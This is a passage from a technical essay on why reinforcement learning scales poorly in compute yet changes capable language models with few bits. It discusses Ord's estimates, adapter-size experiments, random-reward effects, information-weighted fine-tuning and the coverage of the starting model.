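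Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot the AIME score against compute on a logarithmic axis that covers a factor of 100. Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The reinforcement learning line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concludes that matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute takes about a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

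The factor of 10,000 is approximate. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a 60-point gain would take a factor of about 4,300. In a later OpenAI chart covering the training of both o1 and o3, the score rises from 26% to 88% over a factor of 10,000, so 60 points would take a factor of about 7,400. Ord also finds that o3 matched o1 with about a third of the tokens after roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning, which fits the same rule. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on two other benchmarks, but this is weaker support because Ord has to assume that GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

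Reinforcement learning compares even less favorably with pretraining. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Two earlier estimates suggest that matching one such step would take about a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, six instead of three, so matching the same step would take about a 1,000,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

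Scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile, because developers had used so little compute on it. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute used for pretraining. Once it uses as much as pretraining, as a chart from xAI suggested for its model Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the web version of the paper, published in October 2025, Ord expected one more tenfold increase that would add little to the total. By November he allowed for a factor of 10 or 100.

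### Does expensive information explain the shallow slope?

Ord wrote that this poor scaling fits the small amount of information in a reward. There is a mathematical problem with that. Suppose a score S rises by b points for every tenfold increase in computation C:

$$S = a + b\log_{10} C$$

If every bit costs k times as much, the model needs k times the computation to reach the same score:

$$S = a + b\log_{10}\frac{C}{k} = (a - b\log_{10}k) + b\log_{10}C$$

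The line moves to the right and keeps its slope. With k = 30,000 it moves by about 4.5 orders of magnitude, but each further tenfold increase in computation still gains b points. For the slope to be shallower, each bit has to take more computation as training goes on.

Ord accepted this and suggested that they do, because rollouts get longer. During DeepSeek's training of R1, the average rollout grew roughly in a straight line, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps n, the total number of tokens grows with n<sup>2</sup>. A hundred times the computation then pays for only ten times as many steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, then

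$$S = a + b\log_{10} n = a' + \frac{b}{2}\log_{10}C$$

where a′ is another constant. The slope is half what it would have been with rollouts of constant length.

So longer rollouts could explain why reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in computation as pretraining. Ord estimated three times as many (six against two), so part of the gap remains unexplained. Each bit would also take more computation if success rates were close to 100%, or if training repeated the same problems until the model learned things that don't help on other problems.

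Developers can partly control the length of rollouts. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a reward that penalizes thinking time. On some benchmarks, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again as it improved further.

### Measured scaling curves

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on measuring how reinforcement learning scales, mostly with a model of 8 billion weights and mathematics problems. They fit this S-shaped curve to the success rate R on problems held back from training:

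$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

R<sub>0</sub> is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C<sub>mid</sub> is the computation at which the model has made half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If every bit took k times as much computation, C<sub>mid</sub> would be k times as large, while A and B would stay the same. The formula therefore separates the two effects that Ord's critics wanted to distinguish.

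| Run | Ceiling (A) | Steepness (B) | C<sub>mid</sub> in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, rollouts of up to about 14,000 tokens | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Rollouts of up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Batch of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |
| Mathematics and code together, score on code | 0.615 | 1.09 | 1,675 |

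Allowing longer rollouts multiplied the computation needed to reach the midpoint by 4.4 and hardly changed the steepness. This is what we would expect from the objection when the limit on length stays fixed during a run. Longer rollouts also raised the ceiling, so the extra computation produced a gain that more training with short rollouts would not have.

These curves differ greatly from a line that needs 10,000 times the computation to gain 60 points. With B at 1.92, a run goes from 20% to 80% of its total gain with about 4.2 times the computation. By ten times C<sub>mid</sub> it has made about 99% of the gain, so further training adds almost nothing. In the longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the second half followed that curve closely.

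The results probably differ because Khatri and colleagues kept the model fixed and trained it repeatedly on the same 53,000 or so problems, which may have left it little more to learn from them. OpenAI's charts cover two models, and OpenAI may have added problems along the way. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, argue that saturation is to be expected with a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. They varied how many rollouts the model made per problem. The best number rose with the compute budget and then levelled off, and in one series 2,048 rollouts per problem did no better than 512.

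An S-curve is hard to tell from a straight line over a short range. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both to the first 200 steps of training a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, and the two fits were often almost identical. When they continued training to step 350, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Meta reports straight-line growth for Muse Spark on its training problems and smooth improvement on unseen tasks. But Meta measures computation in training steps. If rollouts lengthen during training, later steps use more computation, so the same curve is shallower when plotted against actual computation.

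The choice of score also affects whether the line is straight. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing agents at Google DeepMind. Average reward per game was hard to extrapolate, but they got a straight line when they compared agents by Elo, the rating system from chess. They counted the agent with the higher reward on the same level as the winner. Each tenfold increase in computation added 241 points in one game and 224 in the other, so an agent trained with ten times the computation would win about 80% of such comparisons. These agents were trained from scratch, so they are a poor guide to language models, and even in games, Zheng and colleagues doubt that every task has a scaling law. But percentage on AIME is as arbitrary a unit as average reward, so the slopes that Ord read off OpenAI's charts might not carry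 over to other benchmarks.

### Epoch's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make use of longer outputs. It recommends taking the 10,000 with a grain of salt. The charts have few data points, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the computation axis. (Ord's November paper reproduces a version with relative numbers, which confirms the factor of 100 but not how much computation OpenAI actually used.)

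Epoch's stronger argument is that training methods improve. Epoch points out that the recipe Khatri and colleagues recommend has more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable tests, though those tests used much less computation than OpenAI did. In an early version of the recipe, changing the arithmetic precision of the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning when it was a small part of the total cost. A slope measured on o1 and o3 may therefore describe the methods of 2024 and early 2025 more than reinforcement learning in general.

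Epoch also disputes that long chains of reasoning will stay expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the price of that score fell only about threefold in eight months. Epoch roughly estimates that the price of a fixed level of ability falls 5 to 10 times per year, though it warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate larger ones. This answers Ord's worry about the cost of using models, but doesn't show that the next improvement in ability will be cheap to train.

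### Are the gains deep but narrow?

Ord guessed in his first essay that reinforcement learning has worked so well, even though rewards carry so little information, because it teaches a few skills in great depth. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became far better than people at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining covers every subject that people write about, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that their developers had not planned. Ord predicted that such unplanned abilities would become rarer and that gains would be concentrated on the tasks developers choose to train on.

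Experiments from 2026 show a good deal of transfer between domains, but it is uneven. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a model in each of four domains and calculated its guaranteed minimum accuracy in the other three. Nine of the twelve combinations improved on the base model. Training on mathematics raised the guarantee for general reasoning by 25.9 points, while training on SQL, a language for database queries, lowered the guarantee for mathematics by 4 points.

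*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the answers, improved a model's mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. But rewards from a program that checks answers brought only limited gains on open-ended requests, whichever prompts the model trained on.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other worse. On BoxNet, a planning task that neither had trained on, Qwen's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and Gemma's fell. The researchers attribute this to reinforcement learning making a model favour the strategies that worked in training. This helps on new tasks where those strategies work, but hurts on tasks that need a strategy the model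 now rarely tries.

The same experiment makes it doubtful that narrow gains come from having few bits. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on 40,000 worked solutions, which provide a target at every token. Gemma then got worse on every kind of task outside mathematics, and Qwen on many of them, so the signal with far more bits did more damage to other skills. The number of bits wasn't the only difference, though. The fine-tuning used a learning rate 50 times as high, and another Qwen model had written the solutions, which probably suited Qwen better than Gemma. However, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the fine-tuned Qwen model beat the ones trained with rewards.

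These findings don't settle what happens in the largest models, where developers now use reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once. They also test only part of Ord's prediction, which was mainly about abilities that nobody had aimed for. Researchers can't easily use benchmarks chosen in advance to find out whether such abilities have become rarer.

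## Why a few bits can change a capable model so much

Reinforcement learning often improves a language model within a few hundred training steps, even though the reward for each rollout provides at most one bit. The number of bits can't explain this by itself, because it includes all the information in a signal, whether or not it helps with the task, and leaves out what the model could already do.

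Suppose a model can add and multiply without mistakes, but does the multiplication first in sums like 5 + 2 × 3 only half the time. One graded rollout then gives the one bit needed to show which order is right, and that bit applies to every other sum of this kind. One bit would be far too little to teach multiplication to a model that had never learned it.

### An argument about signal and noise

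A machine-learning researcher built these points into a longer argument in a blog post in July 2026, which he labelled speculative. It has four premises:

1. A reward supplies far fewer bits than next-token prediction does.
2. The bits from prediction are mostly about a different objective. Pretraining improves the model's guess at every token, and success at a given task matters only where it affects those guesses. A reward measures success directly.
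3. The irrelevant bits get in the way. Every token pushes the weights in some direction, and the pushes from incidental tokens drown out the few that would help with the task.
4. A well-pretrained model needs only a small change to do the task well, so a few relevant bits are enough.

The first premise comes from Ord and Patel's calculations, which he accepts. The second is nearly true by definition if the checker tests for what the developers want, and he explicitly sets aside badly designed rewards. But he goes further and calls the reward bit "all signal", which is true of the reward but not of the update, because training after a failed rollout also discourages the steps that were correct. He concedes in a footnote that this noise may be large, and leaves open whether it is worse than the noise in pretraining.

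He offers two pieces of evidence for the third premise. The first is that fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts works less well than a policy gradient, even though fine-tuning provides a target at every token. He cites no experiment for this. Even if true, it would be weak evidence, because the model wrote those targets itself and only the selection of successes adds information about the task. The second is an analogy with pretraining, where the loss drops quickly when developers lower the learning rate late in the run. He thinks this happens because less noise lets the model learn finer details, and reinforcement learning would work for a similar reason.

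The fourth premise rests on general observations. Large gains can appear after as few as ten training steps, while systems that learned Atari games from scratch needed enormous amounts of play. Developers also now put models through *mid-training*, an extra stage of prediction on data that resembles the intended tasks, before reinforcement learning. These observations don't measure how small the necessary change is, but other researchers have measured it.

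### How small a change is enough

Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight in a model. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) instead keeps the original weights fixed and adds a correction to each weight matrix W:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here γ is a fixed scaling factor, and B and A are two thin matrices that training adjusts. The *rank* is the number of columns in B, which is also the number of rows in A. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 correction adjusts 8,192. The corrections for all the matrices make up an *adapter*.

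*LoRA Without Regret*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, compares adapters with full fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the base model Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MATH, a harder set, rewarding correct answers. They searched for the best learning rate for each adapter, since a badly chosen rate could make a small adapter look worse than it is. The rank-1 adapter, with about 3 million parameters (less than 0.04% of the number in the model), reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise in the results.

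The researchers had expected this based on a count of bits. They trained on about 10,000 MATH problems with 32 rollouts each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of parameters in the adapter. Earlier work found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could store about 6 million. The rewards probably carried much less than 320,000 bits. If each problem has one right answer, its 32 rewards can carry at most log<sub>2</sub> 33, or about 5 bits, for a total of about 50,000 bits over the whole run.

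In SFT, low-rank adapters kept pace with full fine-tuning at first but then learned more slowly, and lower-rank adapters slowed sooner. The researchers measured how well the model predicted every token, including tokens that only affect the wording. The result shows that an adapter can run out of capacity for a set of demonstrations, but not that it lacks capacity for what helps with the task.

In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B and harder mathematics problems, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning again produced almost identical learning curves. *Tina*, a family of small reasoning models, provides independent support. These models were trained by applying reinforcement learning to a 1.5-billion-weight model through adapters alone, and they were competitive with other reinforcement-trained models built on the same base.

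These experiments didn't find the lower limit on adapter size, because even a rank-1 adapter can store far more information than the rewards provide. Morris and colleagues trained far fewer parameters with a method they call TinyLoRA. It finds the directions in which each weight matrix has its strongest effect, then fixes some random patterns for adjusting the matrix along those directions. Training sets only the strength of each pattern, and many matrices can share the same strengths, so 13 trained numbers can shift weights throughout a 7.6-billion-parameter model.

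Each of those 13 numbers takes up 16 bits, for a total of 208 bits. Training used 7,500 GSM8K problems, with 4 rollouts per problem and three passes through the data. That makes 90,000 rewards, or at most 90,000 bits, and the finished adapter could store at most about 0.2% of that amount. Morris and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still improved from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning, compared with 83% with SFT. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and SFT reached 84%. SFT worked best with at least a million parameters.

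The starting score is doubtful, though. The paper's results table lists this model at 88.2% on GSM8K before training, and a smaller model with 3 billion weights at 76.0%. Measured from 88.2%, reinforcement learning with 13 parameters gained about 3 points instead of 15, and SFT made the model about 5 points worse. Morris and colleagues took the untrained scores in that table from another paper, so differences in prompts or grading may explain part of the gap.

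GSM8K is also too easy to leave this model much room for improvement. Harder benchmarks give clearer results. These scores are from reinforcement learning on a more difficult set of problems:

| Parameters trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC23 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
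| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 62.5% | 55.2% |

Training 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the average gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 produced 87%. So the fourth premise looks right for this model and these problems, even with the doubt about GSM8K.

Morris and colleagues think the model may already have the knowledge it needs, so training only has to change its style, for example by making its solutions longer. The smallest adapters worked better in larger models. They also worked much better in Qwen models than in Llama models, which needed about ten times as many parameters to perform as well. Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining, and this kind of concern led Thinking Machines Lab to use Llama for its main reinforcement learning experiments.

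### Less information, but "more information-dense"

Morris and colleagues say that reinforcement learning gives the model less information than SFT does, but they also describe reinforcement learning's updates as "more information-dense", which seems to conflict with the first claim.

The first claim is about the training data, and the second is about what the adapter stores. Both methods had the same 208 bits of storage, so if reinforcement learning's updates are denser, this can only mean that the bits it stored were more useful. The paper infers this from accuracy and doesn't measure it separately.

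Their explanation resembles the blog post's third premise. The features of a rollout that affect success tend to occur with high rewards, while irrelevant features occur with high and low rewards alike. Over many fresh rollouts, the effects of the relevant features add up and the others cancel. Demonstrations don't show which features matter, so a model trained with SFT has to learn the phrasing along with the method, and a tiny adapter doesn't have the capacity for both.

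The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't rule out another. For SFT, Morris and colleagues used the answers supplied with the data set instead of text from the model itself, so the model had to adopt somebody else's style. That alone could explain why SFT did badly with 13 parameters. They acknowledge that SFT might behave differently on the model's own outputs.

*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Gernitis, tested whether more detailed rewards need a larger adapter, as they should if the number of bits in the rewards determines how large an adapter has to be. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights received a reward for each rollout, each reasoning step or each token. A rank-1 adapter did about as well as full fine-tuning in all three cases. It scored 55.0% against 55.3% with one reward per rollout, and 42.7% against 42.0% with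 one per token.

Gernitis concludes that the bit count doesn't determine the size of adapter needed, but the runs were probably too short to establish that. Each consisted of 1,600 rollouts of up to 1,536 tokens, or at most 2.5 million token rewards. A rank-1 adapter for a model of this size has roughly a million parameters and might store 2 million bits, so even the most detailed rewards may not have filled it. The test set of 100 problems was also too small to detect a difference of a few points. The 13-parameter result is better evidence against a simple bit count, because the storage in that case was hundreds of times smaller than the upper limit on what the rewards could convey.

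### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced the training data instead of the adapter. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one geometry problem, and its score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

Another of their problems worked about as well and is easier to analyse. The task is to find the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail, and the last step is to calculate the cube root of 2,048. This is about 12.7, although the answer key gives 12.8. The untrained model could usually do everything up to the last step. It answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%.

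Training on a single problem can still produce many rewards. The software filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled 8 rollouts for each copy, so every training step used 1,024 rollouts. The MATH500 score peaked at step 1,860, after about 1.9 million rollouts.

All those rewards still convey very little, because they can't tell an ideal learner more than the answer key itself would. For a model that gives 12.8 a probability of 6.3%, finding out that this is the accepted answer has a surprisal of

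$$\log_2\frac{1}{0.063}\approx 4 \text{ bits}$$

The rewards may also convey a little about the format the checker accepts. After that, further rollouts teach an ideal learner nothing new, but they give the training procedure more chances to strengthen the same habits, such as working through a calculation and stating a final answer.

Those habits matter on other problems too. On one test problem, the untrained model kept repeating a stray word and never gave an answer. Wang and colleagues found that fixing such formatting faults accounted for much of the improvement, whether the model was trained on a single problem or the full set, although training on the sail problem brought clear gains beyond that.

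The model's accuracy on the sail problem approached 100% before step 100, but its average score on six benchmarks rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. By step 1,860, the model was writing multilingual gibberish around the correct calculation for the sail problem, but its solutions to test problems remained readable.

The researchers also changed the answer key and removed parts of the training method, including an *entropy bonus*, which encourages the model to vary its outputs and needs no rewards.

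| Training on the sail problem | Best score on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% |
| Entropy bonus only, no rewards | 63.4% |
| Full method, answer key 929725 | 64.4% |
| Full method, answer key 4 | 57.0% |
| Full method, answer key 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Full method, answer key 12.8 | 74.8% |
| Rewards only, answer key 12.8 | 71.8% |

When the answer key was 929725, the rollouts almost never earned a reward, so the result was close to that of the entropy bonus alone. A correct or nearly correct key raised the score by about another 10 points. When the key was 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes gave, the model learned to give that answer to the sail problem and still finished 21 points above its starting score on MATH500. The effects of the entropy bonus and the rewards must partly overlap, since either one alone produces most of the gain.

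The effect was much smaller outside the Qwen family. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on the sail problem raised its MATH500 score from 40.8% to 45.8%, and training on all 1,209 problems raised it to only 43.2%.

### Rewards that carry no information

Some models improve when trained on rewards assigned by coin toss, which carry no information about whether an answer is right. In experiments described in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

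Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) replicated the contrast between Qwen and Llama. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), training with deliberately incorrect rewards produced large gains for Qwen3-8B, but the performance of Llama and OLMo-2 models stayed low.

The policy gradient alone doesn't predict any improvement. If the reward R is independent of the rollout Y, the average update is

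$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(Y)\big]=\mathbb{E}[R-b]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(Y)\big]=0$$

The second factor is always zero because the probabilities of all possible rollouts must add up to 1, so raising some lowers others. On average, random rewards therefore don't push the model in any particular direction. Individual updates still change the model, and real training methods include steps this formula leaves out.

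One such step is *clipping*, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability from its previous value. The researchers who first reported the effect suggested that clipping favours whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen-Math, this includes writing its reasoning as computer code, which often helps. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) accepts that clipped updates from random rewards change how varied the model's outputs are, but attributes the gains to stronger models producing fewer wrong rollouts, which leaves fewer mistakes for random rewards to reinforce.

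*Exploration vs Exploitation* also cites experiments in which training a model to give less varied output improved its reasoning, with no check on whether its answers were correct. Wang and colleagues got a similar improvement by encouraging more variety. If opposite pressures both help, the untrained model may have a fault that almost any further training corrects. Prompt format could be part of the problem. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, adding the official chat template sharply lowered the untrained Qwen models' scores, so those scores depend heavily on how the question is presented.

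A different explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025. On a benchmark free of this contamination, only correct rewards brought stable improvement.

Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues found gains on arithmetic problems that they had generated themselves (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026). They worked with OLMo-2, a 7-billion-weight model whose developers published copies from many points in its training, and trained these copies with correct rewards and with random ones.

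Neither correct nor random rewards helped a copy of the model from early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens. After 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by 4.3, so the information in the rewards accounted for about 75 points of the gain. After another 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards alone raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%.

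That last figure isn't typical. Four of the eight runs produced nearly all of the gain. Across twelve mid-training copies, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points. The effect can appear or disappear between copies of the same model, which helps explain why other experiments with OLMo found no effect.

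Mao and colleagues then gave two of the copies the same rollouts and the same coin tosses, with 16 runs for each. One copy came from the end of pretraining and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. With rollouts written by the later copy, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Because the data was identical, the effect of a reward can't depend only on how many bits it carries or how good the rollouts are.

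The best runs improved much more. In one, random rewards and rollouts written by the weaker copy raised the later copy from 13.5% to 80.0%, although the average gain in that condition was only 4.5 points. But picking out the best run requires knowing the right answers, so choosing one run out of 16 can add as many as 4 bits of information about the task that the random rewards didn't supply.

A model's score before training may not show how much it needs to change. Two copies of OLMo-2 started at 3.5% in the arithmetic experiments, but with correct rewards their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. This supports the blog post's premise that the starting model matters. The random-reward results also weaken the post's case for emphasizing the precision of rewards, because an improvement after reinforcement learning may depend little on the information in the rewards. A comparison run with random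 rewards can show how much of the improvement depends on that information.

### Finding the useful bits in a demonstration

If irrelevant tokens hold SFT back, giving them less weight should improve it. Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should SFT Learn?*, measure how much the question helps to predict each token of a demonstration. They run a frozen copy of the original model on the demonstration with the question and again without it. The *information gain* for token y<sub>t</sub> is

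$$i_t=\log_2\frac{\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

where π<sub>0</sub> is the frozen model, x is the question and y<sub><t</sub> is the demonstration so far. They divide this by the token's surprisal without the question to get a score c between 0 and 1, counting negative values as 0.

In the demonstration that begins "Multiply first: 2 × 3 = 6", the model might give the "2" a probability of 1/16 without the question and 1/2 with it. The surprisal falls from 4 bits to 1, so the gain is 3 bits and the score is 3/4. After "2 × 3 =", the "6" is easy to predict with or without the question, so its score is close to 0.

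The token's weight in training depends on this score and on p, the probability that the model currently gives it:

$$w=\frac{p\,(e^{c/\lambda}-1)}{1+p\,(e^{c/\lambda}-1)}$$

Gu and colleagues set the constant λ to 0.3. A token with a score of 0 gets no weight. A token with a score of 3/4 gets a weight of about 0.85 if the model gives it a probability of 1/2, but only 0.10 if the probability is 1/100. Because the weight depends on the model's own probability for the token, the update stays close to what the model already does.

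They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem:

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 16.5% |
| Ordinary SFT | 13.8% |
| SFT weighted by the model's current probability for each token | 26.3% |
| GRPO | 28.0% |
| DAPO, a later variant of GRPO | 30.5% |
| SFT weighted by information gain | 31.5% |

With 1,000 demonstrations, weighting by information gain reached 28.9%, more than ordinary SFT achieved with 100,000. This weighting also generally changed the model's parameters less at each step. SFT that ignores much of each demonstration can therefore match reinforcement learning in this setting without rollouts or rewards.

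Most of the improvement over ordinary SFT doesn't require a measure of information. Wu, Zhou and colleagues' simpler method, which weights each token by its current probability, reaches 26.3%. But removing the information score from Gu and colleagues' method lowers its average from 31.5% to 21.9%.

The score measures whether a token depends on the question, not whether the token affects success. In the example, it gives almost no weight to the "6", where a mistake would ruin the answer, and a high weight to a number copied from the question. The score also depends on what the original model has already learned. If a demonstration uses a technique that model hasn't learned, the question may not make the crucial step any easier to predict, and training then ignores the step the model most needs to learn.

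The mathematics results all come from Qwen-Math models, which also improve with random rewards. The gains on programming tasks were smaller. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B improved from 30.9% to 32.8% with ordinary SFT and to 35.4% with weighting by information gain.

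## Why reward teaches little when a model almost always fails

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce things the model already does. If none of the model's rollouts solves a problem, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing about what a solution looks like. The result of training therefore depends heavily on how likely the model is to produce good answers before training starts, which researchers call its *coverage*.

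Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure coverage by the number of attempts a model needs, on average, to produce a best possible answer:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^{\star}_x \mid x)}\right]$$

Here 𝒴*<sub>x</sub> is the set of answers to problem x that earn the highest reward, and π is the probability that the model produces one of them. A smaller C means better coverage. The hardest problems dominate the average. For example, if a model solves one problem half the time and another once in 1,000 attempts, C is (2 + 1,000)/2 = 501.

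### A lock with ten dials

A combination lock with ten dials of ten digits each has 10<sup>10</sup> combinations, so identifying the right one takes about 33 bits of information. Someone who learns only whether the lock opened may need to try them all, which would take 317 years at one try per second, while someone who has watched the owner open it needs only one try. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, a person can set the dials one at a time, with at most ten tries for each, or 100 in total.

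An attempt with nine correct digits earns the same reward as an attempt with none. This makes the success rate very sensitive to how well the model does each step. Suppose each dial is one step of a solution, and the model gets each step right independently with the same probability:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 |
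| 80% | 1 in 9 |
| 90% | 1 in 3 |

Raising the chance of getting each step right from 10% to 50% makes a model about ten million times as likely to complete a ten-step solution. Next-token prediction can produce this kind of improvement because it gives the model a target at every step, even when the model could not have completed the whole solution.

A low prediction loss doesn't guarantee good coverage, though. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, compare the probability of each response in the training data with the probability that the model gives it. Their *coverage profile* is the share of responses that the model makes at least N times too rare:

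$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \mathbb{P}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

π<sub>D</sub> stands for the data and π̂ for the model. If a good solution has a probability of 1/10 in the data and 1/10,000 in the model, it counts against the model at N = 100 but not at N = 10,000. The prediction loss averages over all responses, so it can improve while a few good ones become very rare. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the match to the data improved steadily, but coverage sometimes got worse.

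A good coverage profile is provably necessary and sufficient for *best-of-N* sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the best. For methods like GRPO, some form of coverage is only thought to be necessary.

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) distinguish between the number of rewards a learner needs and the number of samples it has to draw from the model. They study a simplified model that learns only how to weigh a fixed set of features, and a method that deliberately seeks out informative answers can teach it with few rewards, even when coverage is poor. But the method may still have to draw an enormous number of samples to find those answers. In their framework, poor coverage always increases the computation needed, though it doesn't always increase the number of rewards needed.

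### Groups that give no update

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rollouts all fail. If the success rate is p, a group of G rollouts contains no success with probability (1 − p)<sup>G</sup>:

| Success rate | Groups of 16 with no success | Groups of 64 | Groups of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 77% |
| 1% | 85% | 53% | 8% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.1% | almost none |

At a success rate of one in a million, developers would need about 3 million rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

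Rare successes also make the updates noisy. With a success rate of 1%, 16 rollouts contain 0.16 successes on average, with a standard deviation of 0.40, which is 2.5 times the average. With a success rate of 50%, they contain 8 successes on average, with a standard deviation of 2, which is a quarter of the average. At a 1% success rate, it takes 1,584 rollouts to bring the standard deviation down to a quarter of the average. With only 16, the model usually gets no update from such a problem and occasionally gets a large one.

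The direction of that large update depends on a single rollout. If the model reached the right answer by a bad method, training reinforces that method, and the group has no other successes to correct it. Training on many problems at once averages out some of this noise.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the starting success rate matters. They rewarded models for producing the exact film quotation that begins "life is like a box of chocolates". Qwen2-7B already produced it about 3.5% of the time. It showed no visible progress for about 40 training steps, then learned to produce the quotation reliably. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned. Fine-tuning a model on the quotation beforehand made reinforcement learning quick, while fine-tuning it to avoid the quotation made reinforcement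 learning fail completely.

The experiment doesn't establish a general threshold between 0.5% and 3.5%. The two models also differ in size, and a 0.5% success rate still gives one success per 200 rollouts on average. With enough rollouts per step, the smaller model might have learned too.

### Raising the success rate first

A *curriculum* orders the training problems so that the model sometimes succeeds at each stage. For the lock, a teacher could set nine dials correctly and leave the last one to the learner, who finds the right digit within ten tries. The teacher then leaves two dials, one of which the learner already knows, and so on. The learner needs at most 100 tries in total, even though it is still rewarded only for opening the lock. However, the teacher must know the combination.

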